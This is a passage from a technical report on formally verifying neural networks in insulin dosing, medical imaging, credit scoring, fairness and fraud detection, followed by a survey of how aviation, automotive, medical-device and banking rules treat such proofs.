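A prediction can be correct and the patient still come to harm, so some researchers have verified the controller together with a model of the patient. Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2017), in *Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model*, did this for a controller that switches between preset insulin rates. It contains no neural network, but it shows what a full closed-loop claim involves:

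- The patient eats 50 to 90 grams of carbohydrate at the start, with glucose between 120 and 160 mg/dL.
- The controller runs for 720 minutes, and the sensor may be wrong by up to 10 mg/dL in either direction.
- Glucose must never fall below 70 or rise above 300 mg/dL, and must lie between 70 and 180 in the last two hours.

The patient is represented by the Dalla Man model, a set of differential equations for how glucose and insulin move through the body. The FDA accepts simulations with this model in place of animal trials. Chen and colleagues adapted Flow*, a tool that calculates all the states such equations can reach, and completed each verification run within half an hour. They used one published set of patient parameters and left out exercise.

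Such a proof applies to a real patient only to the extent that the patient model is accurate. Kushner and colleagues report limited success in fitting these models to individuals, because each patient has many parameters to estimate and some of the quantities in the models, such as the insulin concentration in the blood plasma, are hard or impossible to measure. The simulators can also produce impossible values. Bagheri and colleagues had to discard 10 of their 30 virtual patients because the simulated glucose became negative.

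A verifier can treat each parameter as a range, so that one proof covers many patients, but every added range loosens the bounds. Sampling takes less computation. *SENTIL* (2026) describes a tool that ran 1,000 24-hour simulations of an insulin pump in 4.3 minutes, varying insulin sensitivity, body weight, sensor noise and four other factors. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020) gives a guarantee with 95% confidence about a daily upper limit on glucose for a simulated adolescent who eats two to five meals. Both results are statistical and concern simulated patients. Even if none of 1,000 random runs failed, up to about 0.3% of simulated days could still end in a failure, at 95% confidence.

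A backup controller offers less protection in insulin dosing than in an aircraft. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) pairs a neural insulin controller with a backup that switches the pump off. The goal is to keep glucose between 4 and 11 mmol/L (72 to 198 mg/dL) in a linear patient model. Switching the pump off is the strongest action the backup can take, but insulin already in the body keeps lowering glucose. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup while glucose is still normal, based on a prediction that it will fall too low.

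Neural networks that dose insulin have reached small human trials. The review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes AIDANET, an insulin-dosing system in which an 11-kilobyte neural network replaces an optimisation program of about 3,500 kilobytes. Six adults used the neural network version for a week. On past data, 99% of the network's small doses differed from the original program's by less than 0.032 units of insulin, and none differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL.

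AIDANET looks like the best target for verification in this sector because it is tiny, it imitates an existing calculation, and its developers can state what it must do. A natural property to prove is that the network outputs a dose of zero whenever the readings are low and falling. The property concerns only the network, so a proof would hold whatever the patient's physiology. It would also cover combinations of readings that did not occur in six people over a week.

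### Medical images

Verification has achieved much less on scans. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) write in *NNV3* that exact verification fails on high-dimensional segmentation, which means labelling every pixel, for example as lung or background. For networks that segment lung X-rays, their tool uses a statistical method from *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025). The method runs the network on thousands of randomly altered images, fits a simpler model to the results, and widens that model's predictions until they contain nearly all the outputs.

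In a demonstration on an object detector, this took 9,230 samples per property. It guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that the output for a new random alteration will fall within the predicted outputs at least 99.9% of the time, but the exceptions can include an alteration that hides a tumour. Tumlin and colleagues also extended exact methods to three-dimensional data, which could include CT scans, but demonstrated them on four-frame videos of handwritten digits. They proved the network robust on 7 of 10 videos when pixels could change by up to one grey level, and on the same number for limits of two and three.

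Verifying classifiers of small images is easier, though still hard. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) aimed to prove that a network's explanation, the pixels that most influenced its answer, stays nearly the same when pixel values change by up to ε = 0.025, about six grey levels. The images were skin photographs and chest X-rays of 28 by 28 pixels. The method gave useful bounds only for networks with special training. A pneumonia network trained in the standard way withstood attacks well, but the method could prove nothing about it.

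At that size the images have lost much of what a radiologist looks for. If a chest X-ray is 350 millimetres wide, each of the 28 pixel columns covers 12.5 millimetres, so a 5-millimetre nodule is less than half a pixel wide. A proof about the small image can't establish that a device would find the nodule.

Larger images are within reach of randomised smoothing, which *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) applied to five data sets and three existing networks. The program adds random noise to many copies of a scan, cleans each copy with a denoising network, segments it, and takes a vote on every pixel. If a share p of the votes agree under noise of standard deviation σ, the result for that pixel can't change within a distance of

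σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. The distance is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99 it is 0.58. Spread evenly over 256 by 256 pixels, that allows each one to change by about half a grey level. The guarantee is again statistical, because the program estimates p from a sample of votes, and it applies to the voting system, not to the original network.

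### Scanner noise, movement and a new hospital

Scanner noise is the disturbance in real scans that comes closest to what these methods cover. Suppose the noise in a CT scan has a standard deviation of 10 units, and the device maps a display range of 400 units to a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, the standard deviation is 0.025, the same as the ε in the X-ray study. But about a third of normally distributed values deviate from the mean by more than one standard deviation, so a repeat scan of the same patient would almost certainly fall outside the region. For a scan of 512 by 512 pixels, ε would have to be roughly five times as large to contain most repeat scans.

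Movement changes pixels far more, because a shift of one pixel can turn dark lung into bright bone. If the whole image moves sideways by a fraction s of a pixel, each pixel's new value is (1 − s) times its old value plus s times its neighbour's. An engineer can then make s the only input to the query, as with uniform fog. Breathing during the scan distorts the image unevenly and has no formula this simple.

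Moving a device to a new hospital changes the scanners, the patients and the proportion of them who are sick, rather than perturbing an existing image. Only a test on the new hospital's own scans can show how the device performs there.

*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) uses a standard collection of medical images to estimate how often a network keeps its answer under naturally occurring corruptions. It argues that the worst case is the wrong measure for realistic disturbances. This is sensible for random noise, which is not chosen to cause errors. It is less suitable where one rare pattern recurs, such as an artefact that appears whenever a patient has a certain implant, because an average over all patients could hide a failure in every patient with that implant.

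### Proof and clinical evidence

Doctors may reasonably object that none of this shows whether patients do better, which a trial can show. *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* reports on 36 adults who used each treatment for 12 days. Compared with the pump, the automated system raised the time in the target range from 61% to 69% and lowered the time below 3.9 mmol/L (70 mg/dL) from 3.5% to 1.6%. Those figures reflect the effects of faulty sensors, forgotten meals and real bodies, which no patient model fully represents.

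The same trial shows how little such studies can reveal about rare errors. The system was active for about 390 patient-days, or some 112,000 decisions if a controller sets a dose every five minutes. Even if none had been dangerous, and assuming the decisions were independent, the trial could rule out only dangerous-error rates above 1 in 37,000 with 95% confidence. At a rate just below that, 100,000 users would receive about 770 dangerous decisions a day. Monitoring after launch would find many of them, but only after they had caused harm, and only if someone linked that harm, such as a night-time collapse, to the pump.

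A proof can rule out such an error before launch if someone has thought to specify it. Kushner's networks are the best example, because checking one simple property revealed a reversed effect of insulin that a good accuracy score had hidden. But many dangerous doses result from wrong information rather than a faulty calculation. *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* (Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) tested a system that uses a network to detect meals and recommend insulin for them. About one in six of its detections was false. A verifier cannot determine whether the patient has eaten, but it could check that the dose after any detection stays below an amount that would be safe without a meal. Clinicians would have to determine that amount from trials.

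For dosing, trials and patient data should set the limits and measure the benefit, and verification should check that the network's doses stay within those limits for every combination of readings. Nobody can yet write down comparable limits for imaging, so a manufacturer with a fixed budget would learn more from testing its device on scans from another ten hospitals than from proving robustness to changes of a few grey levels.

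## Finance: credit scores, fairness and fraud detection

Credit scoring, unlike medical imaging, has named inputs and requirements that are easy to state. German Credit, a public data set popular with researchers, describes each of its 1,000 borrowers by 20 attributes. Lenders still often avoid neural networks. Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela (2024), in *A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks*, link this to the difficulty of certifying that a trained network follows rules such as the requirement that a higher income never lowers the score.

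### Two applicants who differ only in income

The rule about income is a monotonicity property, which compares two applicants. Let s be the score, i and i′ two incomes, and z all the other inputs. The requirement is that

for every z, i and i′: if i ≤ i′, then s(i, z) ≤ s(i′, z).

One run of the network can't violate this, because a violation consists of two scores in the wrong order.

Take a network whose only input is income, in units of 100,000 euros:

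s(i) = ReLU(i) − 2·ReLU(i − 1).

Between 0 and 1 the second unit is inactive, so the score equals the income. Above 1, each extra unit of income adds 1 to the score through the first ReLU and subtracts 2 through the second, so the score falls by 1. Since s(1) = 1 but s(2) = 0, an applicant who earns 200,000 euros gets the same score as one who earns nothing. If nobody in the lender's data earns more than 100,000 euros, the score always rises with income there, and no test on those records will reveal the fault.

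A verifier can find it by examining two copies of the network at once. The engineer makes the lower income i and the difference d the inputs, and joins the copies into a single network:

t(i, d) = s(i + d) − s(i).

The property is that t is never negative when i and d are between 0 and 1. The verifier finds the counterexample i = 1, d = 1, where t = −1. The joined network has four ReLUs instead of two, and the verifier must track how the two copies are related. Even for the score s(i) = i, which satisfies the property, computing the ranges of i + d and i separately gives [0, 2] and [0, 1], which would allow a difference of −1. Linear bound propagation cancels the i and leaves d, which is never negative.

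VNN-LIB 2.0 was meant to make this merging unnecessary, but according to Ladner and colleagues, some tools in the 2026 contest fell back on version 1.0 when they encountered constructs they didn't support.

Another method needs only one copy and bounds the slope of the score. A ReLU has slope 1 when active and 0 when inactive, so the example has slope 1 for incomes between 0 and 1, and slope 1 − 2 = −1 above that. A network is monotonic if the slope is never negative. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) turns monotonicity checks into optimisation problems that standard software can solve, with a 0-or-1 variable for each ReLU.

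Neither method is fast on every network. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) classifies monotonicity for ReLU networks as co-NP-complete, so a given violation can be checked quickly, but no known method can always show quickly that none exists. Checking that an output stays within fixed limits is equally hard in the worst case, and Wurm notes that an existing checker for such limits can also decide monotonicity. A credit network with a few dozen inputs is small by current standards, even after doubling.

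The phrase "all else equal" is ambiguous when one input depends on another. Suppose the network receives both income and the ratio of debt to income. If income rises while the ratio stays fixed, debt must rise too. The lender probably means an applicant who still owes 20,000 euros but earns 50,000 instead of 40,000, so that the ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.4. To cover this case, it is enough to prove two simpler properties: that the score never falls when income rises at a fixed ratio, and that it never falls when the ratio falls at a fixed income. Together these are somewhat stricter than the original rule, so a counterexample to either may be acceptable to the lender.

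### Proving monotonicity or building it in

If the proof fails, the developers have to change the network and try again. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022) describes a way to do this for credit scoring. Training adds a penalty for monotonicity violations, multiplied by a weight λ. Developers start with λ = 0, train the network and check it for monotonicity. If the check finds a violation, they increase λ and retrain, repeating until it finds none. They can't rely on the penalty alone because it doesn't measure violations exactly.

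An additive model makes the check much easier. Its score is a sum of small networks that each take one input, so the rule about income concerns only one of them. If that network has a single hidden layer of k ReLUs, its graph has at most k + 1 straight pieces, and a short program can calculate the slope of each. However, the model can't represent interactions, such as debt mattering more when income is low, unless the designers add networks that take two inputs.

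Developers can also build the network so that a higher income cannot lower the score. This is guaranteed if every weight on every path from income to the score is zero or positive and the activation functions never decrease. The weight of −2 in the example would break this rule. A reviewer can check the signs with a few lines of code, and the result holds for every income and every combination of the other inputs.

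This restriction also rules out some sensible scores. A lender may want the score to rise until income reaches 100,000 euros and then stay level. With income i measured in units of 100,000 euros, the function ReLU(i) − ReLU(i − 1) does this and is monotonic, but it contains a negative weight. No ReLU network with only non-negative weights can level off this way, because its slope can only stay the same or increase as income rises. Designers can solve the problem with an activation function that has an upper limit, such as min(max(0, z), 1).

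Building monotonicity into the network also helps when the program rounds its results. If a proof assumes exact arithmetic, the deployed score can still fall by up to the rounding margin. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so a network with non-negative weights and a simple activation function such as ReLU stays exactly monotonic if the program performs the additions in the same order for both applicants.

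For a new credit network, a monotonic design is usually better than a later proof, provided that it predicts defaults equally well. A verifier is more useful when the lender buys a finished network or when the developers imposed the rule only during training. The American credit-scoring company FICO describes training of this kind. Its *Trusted AI* gives the example that a higher ratio of payment to balance owed should improve the score. In an earlier article in the series, also titled *Trusted AI*, Zoldi says that the company adds constraints to ordinary gradient-descent training that guarantee monotonicity. An independent reviewer could use a verifier to check this claim without repeating the training.

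### Changing only a protected attribute

Individual fairness, in the sense that most verification studies use, also compares two applicants. Let p be a protected attribute, such as sex, race or age, and z the other inputs. The requirement is that

for every z, p and p′: decision(p, z) = decision(p′, z).

*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) illustrates how to check this with a small network that decides on job applicants. The network's inputs are an interview score from 1 to 5, between 0 and 5 years of experience, and gender. That makes 60 possible applicants, or 30 pairs who differ only in gender. For interview scores of 4 and 5, FairQuant calculates that outputs range from 1.49 to 2.65 for women and from 1.0 to 2.36 for men. Any output above 0 is a positive decision, so both applicants in each of the 12 pairs in this group are accepted, and 40% of the pairs are settled in one step. FairQuant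 then splits the remaining group and repeats the calculation. It can't prove that every pair is treated equally, because a woman with an interview score of 1 and three years of experience is accepted while the equivalent man is rejected.

Kim and colleagues count over 435 trillion possible individuals for one German Credit network. Testing them one by one, at a million per second, would take a computer about 14 years.

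The first large study, *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022), covered 25 networks of 10 to 318 neurons. Sixteen came from Kaggle, a website where data scientists share code, and most of the others from earlier research. The logic solver Z3 could settle only one of the 25 directly within 30 hours. Fairify's method makes the queries smaller by dividing the inputs into boxes and removing the neurons that are always inactive within a box. After 30 minutes per network, it had found counterexamples to fairness for 19 and had no overall answer for six. With an hour and smaller boxes, it found counterexamples for three of those six, but it never proved any network fair over the whole input space.

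Biswas and Rajan write that "19 out of 25 models were verified", but they count refuted networks as verified, so a hurried reader could mistake networks found unfair for networks proved fair. The results for individual boxes are more informative. In one German Credit network, Fairify proved 199 of the 201 boxes fair and found counterexamples in the other two, which shows developers where the problem is.

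Some of the proofs also cover only a reduced version of the network. If Z3 still runs out of time, Fairify removes neurons that were inactive in simulations but might become active for other inputs. The resulting proof would apply if a lender deployed the reduced network, as Biswas and Rajan suggest, but not if it kept the original.

Kim and colleagues ran both tools on the same 25 networks and seven others, four of which were larger than any of the 25. The table gives the share of possible inputs for which each tool proved the decision fair, with a limit of about 30 minutes per network.

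| Data set and protected attribute | Networks | Hidden neurons | Proved by Fairify | Proved by FairQuant | Time for FairQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, age | 8 | 18–300 | 1–77% | 84–96% | 0.4–71 s |
| German Credit, age | 5 | 9–124 | 0–99% | 33–99.8% | 0.3–32 s |
| US census income, gender | 12 | 10–200 | 0–0.6% | 19–91% | 0.9 s–8 min |
| Compas (reoffending), race | 7 | 24–10,000 | 0–80% | 97–98% | 0.01–101 s |

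FairQuant found counterexamples for all 32 networks, so no verifier could have proved any of them entirely fair. For the first three data sets, the rest of each input space remained undecided. When FairQuant finds a counterexample in a small enough region, it stops and counts the whole region as undecided, so the true shares may be higher than those in the table.

### How to read a fairness percentage

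Only one of the four data sets, German Credit, concerns lending. The census networks predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and the bank marketing networks predict whether a client will open a term deposit. The results show what the tools can handle but do not measure how fairly banks lend.

The percentages also give every possible combination of inputs the same weight. One of Fairify's counterexamples is a pair of 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week. Real applicants are concentrated in a tiny part of the input space, so a network could be fair for 95% of possible inputs but unfair to many actual applicants. Kim and colleagues note that FairQuant could weight inputs by a realistic distribution instead. NNV3, the tool that Tumlin and colleagues also applied to medical images, reports the share of given inputs for which it can prove fairness. If those inputs are past applications,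 the figure is easier to interpret because it describes real applicants.

A network may be proved fair for a high percentage of inputs because it gives nearly everyone the same answer. Zhang and Sun (2025) point out in *Correct-By-Construction* that a network with all its weights set to zero is perfectly fair. FairQuant proved more than 99% of inputs fair for two German Credit networks, which classified 70.7% and 69.3% of borrowers correctly. About 70% of the borrowers in that data set are good risks, so a program that approved everybody would do about as well. The other three networks classified 73% to 75% of borrowers correctly, and FairQuant proved between 33% and 58% of their inputs fair.

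Zhang and Sun base their training method on this observation. They start with a network that is provably fair but useless, then improve its accuracy with updates that provably preserve fairness. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) instead repairs a network that is already biased. The tool bounds the network's output for everyone who resembles a chosen applicant apart from the protected attribute, and adjusts the weights until all of them get the same decision. The guarantee covers only the groups around the chosen applicants. For other applicants, the evidence is experimental. Over the full input space, the tool improved fairness by an average of 93% in relative terms, compared with 73% for the best earlier method.

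It is much simpler for a lender not to give the network the protected attribute. The decision then can't change when only that attribute changes, whatever the weights are. Verification helps only if the attribute has to remain an input, for example because a lender may use age for some purposes. Biswas and Rajan allow for this with targeted queries, which restrict the property to a group such as salespeople who work more than 50 hours a week.

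They also test a relaxed definition, in which the two people may differ slightly in other respects, such as by five years in age. Almost no useful model can satisfy it for every such pair. Suppose a model ignores sex and approves everyone who earns at least 30,000 euros. It approves a woman who earns 30,000 euros and rejects a man who earns 29,999. If the definition allows incomes to differ by one euro, the income cut-off makes the model violate it, even though the model does not discriminate by sex. An engineer can avoid this problem by requiring similar scores instead of identical decisions.

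### Postcodes and approval rates

Proving individual fairness, or removing the protected attribute, does not prevent discrimination through other inputs. For example, in a city where 80% of loan applicants from one ethnic group and 20% from another live in the north, a network could approve only northern applicants. It would never use ethnicity, so the individual fairness proof would succeed, but 80% of applicants from the first group and 20% from the second would get a loan.

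The proof is valid because the query changes the applicant's ethnicity but not their postcode, although the two are closely linked in the city. Adding the postcode to the protected attributes would reveal the model's dependence on it, but shopping habits or the applicant's school might carry similar information. Income also differs between groups, and few lenders would agree to ignore it. Someone has to judge which of these inputs are legitimately connected with repayment.

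Equal approval rates are a form of group fairness, which depends on how common each kind of applicant is. An ordinary proof doesn't account for those frequencies, so it can't establish approval rates. Researchers have developed probabilistic verifiers for group fairness, but these need a model of the population. A lender can also run the network on its records of past applicants and count the approvals in each group. The resulting rates are exact for those applicants and reasonable estimates for future ones, as long as the mix of applicants doesn't change much.

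Equal approval rates can also hide discrimination. Biswas and Rajan cite the objection that two groups can suffer the same amount of it. If a network rejects 50 qualified women in one occupation because they are women, and 50 qualified men in another because they are men, the overall rates may match. An individual fairness query would find both kinds of discrimination. A lender therefore needs the count of approvals as well as the paired comparison, but the comparison doesn't require a verifier if sex is not an input to the network.

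### Fraud detection

In fraud detection, some people who supply the inputs want the network to be wrong. Local robustness was meant to address similar attacks, in which someone slightly alters an image to change its classification. But the set of changes a thief can make to a card payment has a very different shape from a small region around an image.

A thief with a stolen card can choose the amount, time and shop, and often the device and delivery address, but can't change the cardholder's date of birth or past purchases. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (2024) therefore separates editable from non-editable inputs. *FraudBench* (2026) adds that a payment must be valid, with a positive amount and a single category for each field, because the bank can often reject an impossible record before it reaches the model.

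Suppose an engineer ignores all this, scales every input to run from 0 to 1, and asks for robustness within ε = 0.05:

- If amounts run up to 10,000 euros, the amount may change by 500 euros in either direction. This could turn a purchase of 20 euros into one of 520.
- The payment may move by just over an hour, although a thief can wait until the afternoon at no cost.
- Three 0-or-1 inputs record the type of shop. The region contains the meaningless values (0.95, 0.05, 0.05), but does not include a different shop, which would change two of the inputs by 1.
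- The cardholder's age may change by several years, which no thief can bring about.

The proof would cover many payments that can't occur and leave out some of the easiest ways to disguise a fraudulent payment. A better query fixes the inputs that the thief can't change, gives each of the others its own range, and treats every type of shop as a separate case.

The query must also include relations between inputs. If the cardholder's past purchases average 50 euros, the ratio of a 400-euro payment to that average is 8, and reducing the payment to 200 euros must also reduce the ratio to 4. Past purchases fix the average, so the engineer can express this relation as the linear constraint amount − 50 × ratio = 0. According to Ladner and colleagues, VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express linear arithmetic constraints, and version 2.0 was designed to handle them. With an older tool, the engineer can add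 a first layer to the network that calculates the ratio from the amount.

Even with a realistic set of changes, the property can be too strict. A thief who buys groceries for 15 euros at noon may produce the same record as the cardholder would, and no network can tell identical records apart. Requiring an alert for every payment a thief could make would therefore block the customer too. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and an engineer requires an alert throughout a region that contains 0.5% of the legitimate payments. A million payments would then include 1,000 frauds and produce about 5,000 false alerts.

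More modest properties avoid this drawback. An engineer could require that the fraud score never falls when the number of purchases in the past hour rises, or that changing only the browser's language never cancels an alert. A thief can easily change the language, whereas splitting one large purchase into many small ones takes time and attracts attention. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) cites earlier work that weighs the cost of each change against its benefit to the attacker. It also notes that a human investigator may stop an attack that fools the model, so a successful attack has to look ordinary to a person too. At the time, nobody had compared the proposed measures of "ordinary" with investigators' judgement.

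When a bank retrains a fraud model to keep up with criminals, repeating the proof may take only minutes for a small network, but the query can also be out of date. If the developers scale amounts by the average in the latest data, the same limit in euros becomes a different number in the query file. The proof also covers only the input changes that the engineer listed as possible for an attacker. Once thieves learn to imitate an input that was treated as fixed, such as the customer's usual device, the proof no longer covers their attacks. Somebody who follows current fraud cases has to review the list, even when the network has not changed.

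The benefit is smaller still where banks use tree-based models, which a neural network verifier can't check. *FraudBench* describes these models as a feature of fraud detection in production. Banks also have conventional safeguards, such as a limit on how much a new device can transfer, which apply however a thief disguises the payment.

### Evidence of use by banks and lenders

A brief search found no bank or lender that reports using formal verification on a production model. This is weak evidence that none does, because financial firms publish little about how they check their models and have good reason to keep the details of fraud detection secret. The published cases closest to production use other methods. FICO builds monotonicity into training, and *Constrained Adaptive Attack* mentions robustness research with a major bank, but that research tested attacks and did not attempt proofs.

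The lack of cases in credit scoring is understandable, because a lender can guarantee the two most popular properties, monotonicity and independence from a protected attribute, by choosing a suitable model design. Verification is more useful to a bank that buys a network from a supplier and can examine the weights but not redesign the model. If the network has a few dozen named inputs, then before signing the contract the bank could check every monotonicity rule in its lending policy and ask the supplier to explain each counterexample.

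## What approval requires, and what the evidence costs

A bank that checks a supplier's network before signing a contract does so to protect itself. None of the main rules for banks, medical devices, aircraft or road vehicles requires anyone to prove a property of a neural network. The rules mostly let applicants choose their evidence, so applicants have to decide whether a proof is worth the effort when reviewers are more used to tests.

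### Aviation

For conventional aircraft software, DO-333, a supplement to the main standard, DO-178C, already lets manufacturers replace some tests with formal proofs if they can justify that the method is sound. Airbus did this for parts of the A380's software. Neural networks don't fit DO-178C well, because it calls for engineers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and nobody can identify the weights that implement a requirement such as "turn away from the intruder".

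EASA, the European regulator, is therefore writing separate rules. In November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications on "AI trustworthiness" in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes it as the first step of a longer rulemaking task. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the specifications to each area of aviation.

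EASA also issues concept papers, which it can refer to in individual certification projects before binding rules exist. Issue 02, from 2024, sets out objectives for machine learning, but EASA states that it is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". In June 2026 EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August. It adds coverage of reinforcement learning, which Boeing used to train its collision avoidance network, and of systems that run with little or no human intervention.

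An applicant can offer a proof as evidence for some of these objectives, but EASA recommended no specific tool in the ForMuLA report. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that there are still no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods to use. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) listed "robustness testing" and performance monitoring among the evidence it expects, but did not mention proofs.

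EASA's research project on approving machine learning, MLEAP, ran for two years, and its conclusions do not bind the agency. The contractors were Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE, and Numalis, which sells a formal verification tool. One of the project's three tasks was to evaluate ways of checking robustness and stability, and ACAS Xu was one of its test cases. According to EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the contractors also tried tools for judging whether a data set is complete and representative. They had identified more than fifteen factors that affect this judgement, and no tool could isolate even some of them. A manufacturer could therefore finish every proof about a network and still depend on expert opinion to show that its data match the operating domain.

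In its August 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) favours existing standards where they fit. For software they don't fit, the FAA and NASA are considering an alternative called the Overarching Properties, according to *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report the FAA sponsored.

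The industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE have been preparing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EASA still described it as work in progress in 2024. Applicants should check its status with the publisher and the regulator, because an industry standard becomes a recognised way to comply only when a regulator accepts it.

### Road vehicles

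ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, covers hazards caused by faults. It grades functions from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most critical. At levels C and D it recommends formal verification of conventional software, but only other methods get its stronger grade, "highly recommended". A second standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera that can't see a pedestrian against a low sun.

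ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI. Developers who follow it must make an assurance argument supported by evidence, which could include a proof. Compliance is voluntary unless a customer or regulator demands it. In Europe, an authority must approve a new type of vehicle before it can be sold, whereas American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so an American carmaker might not have to show a proof to anyone outside the company until an investigation or a lawsuit.

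### Medical devices

The FDA asks manufacturers for evidence that a device is safe and effective for its intended use, but does not require formal proof. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices covers a device's whole life, from the choice of data to monitoring after sale. Since 2014, the FDA has recommended that manufacturers of infusion pumps, including insulin pumps, submit a safety case. A proof that a network never gives insulin when glucose is low and falling would fit easily into a safety case.

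Verification could be more useful for planned changes. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan describes the intended modifications, the protocol for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new submission. A plan for a dosing network could include the query files and a rule that a retrained version can be used on patients only if the verifier proves every query again.

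European device law requires manufacturers to develop software "in accordance with the state of the art", taking verification and validation into account, but does not specify a method. For most devices above the lowest risk class, an independent organisation called a notified body reviews the evidence. Its reviewers may know far more about clinical trials than about VNN-LIB, so the manufacturer would have to explain in plain words what the proof covers.

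### Banks

On 17 April 2026, American supervisors replaced SR 11-7, their long-standing guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies jointly issued the replacement, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, which is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers conventional statistical models and neural networks that score borrowers, but excludes generative AI and AI agents. It "does not set forth enforceable standards", so a bank will not face criticism merely for departing from it. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

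To validate a model under the guidance, reviewers assess whether its design makes sense, compare its outputs with what later happened, and keep monitoring it in use. The guidance does not include formal proof in any of these steps, but a monotonicity proof would fit the design assessment because it shows that the score responds to income in the direction the lender intended. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, the agencies suggest interpretability measures or comparison with other models.

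The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also used *Model Risk Management* (2026) to withdraw its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. The agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, so more specific expectations may follow.

The EU AI Act, which is binding, classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. High-risk systems need "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", but the Act does not say what level is appropriate or how to demonstrate it. For credit scoring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act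 lists directly, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

### The rules side by side

| Rule or guidance | Status in October 2026 | What it asks for | Place of formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-333 (conventional aircraft software) | In use | Evidence that the code meets traceable requirements | Accepted in place of some tests |
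| EASA's NPA 2025-07 and concept papers | Proposals and non-binding guidance | Evidence of "AI trustworthiness" | Possible evidence for some objectives |
| FAA roadmap | In use as a plan; alternative methods under study | Existing standards where they fit | Neither required nor excluded |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Still in progress in 2024; current status needs checking | A development process for machine learning in aircraft | Depends on the final text |
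| ISO 26262 | In use, voluntary | Safety measures graded by ASIL | Recommended for conventional software at levels C and D |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024, voluntary | An assurance argument for AI | Possible evidence |
| FDA rules and guidance | Law in force; guidance partly in draft in 2025 | Evidence of safety and effectiveness | Possible evidence |
| EU device law | In force | Software developed to "the state of the art" | Possible evidence |
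| SR 26-2 (US banks) | In force since April 2026, not enforceable | Validation suited to the model's risk | Not mentioned under validation |
| EU AI Act, credit scoring | Duties apply from 2 December 2027 | "Appropriate" accuracy and robustness | Not mentioned |

An international standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, also describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. An applicant can cite it to show that the approach is established, but a regulator doesn't have to accept the result.

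### A runway system at the highest assurance level

In their report, Paul and colleagues work through an assurance argument for a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft back to the centre of the runway after touchdown. The aircraft has a camera on its nose and one on each wing. For each camera, a filter rejects unusual images, and a network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle of its nose. A flight management system combines the three estimates and instructs the autopilot. Because wrong steering during a landing could be catastrophic, Paul and colleagues assumed Design Assurance Level A. The report is research and does not represent FAA policy.

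The argument uses the three Overarching Properties. Intent means that the written requirements capture what the operator needs. Correctness means that the component meets those requirements under foreseeable operating conditions. Innocuity means that anything in the component beyond those requirements causes no unacceptable harm. Paul and colleagues support each property with a set of premises, and every premise needs its own evidence.

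Verifier results belong mainly under Correctness, where they can link a network property, such as robustness, to the hazards engineers identified for the aircraft. The table compares the main claims with the evidence that could support them.

| Claim | Possible evidence | What a verifier could add |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements are right and complete | Review by pilots, engineers and the regulator | Counterexamples that reveal a badly worded requirement |
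| The training data suit the operating conditions | Analysis of the data | Nothing |
| The network meets its requirements | Tests on data the developers have never seen | Proofs for all inputs in a stated set |
| The program on the aircraft behaves like the network | Tests on the final hardware | A proof with a margin for rounding |
| Each known failure has a safeguard | Hazard assessment and system design | Further examples of failure |
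| Cameras, image processing and autopilot work properly | Existing aviation standards | Little or nothing |

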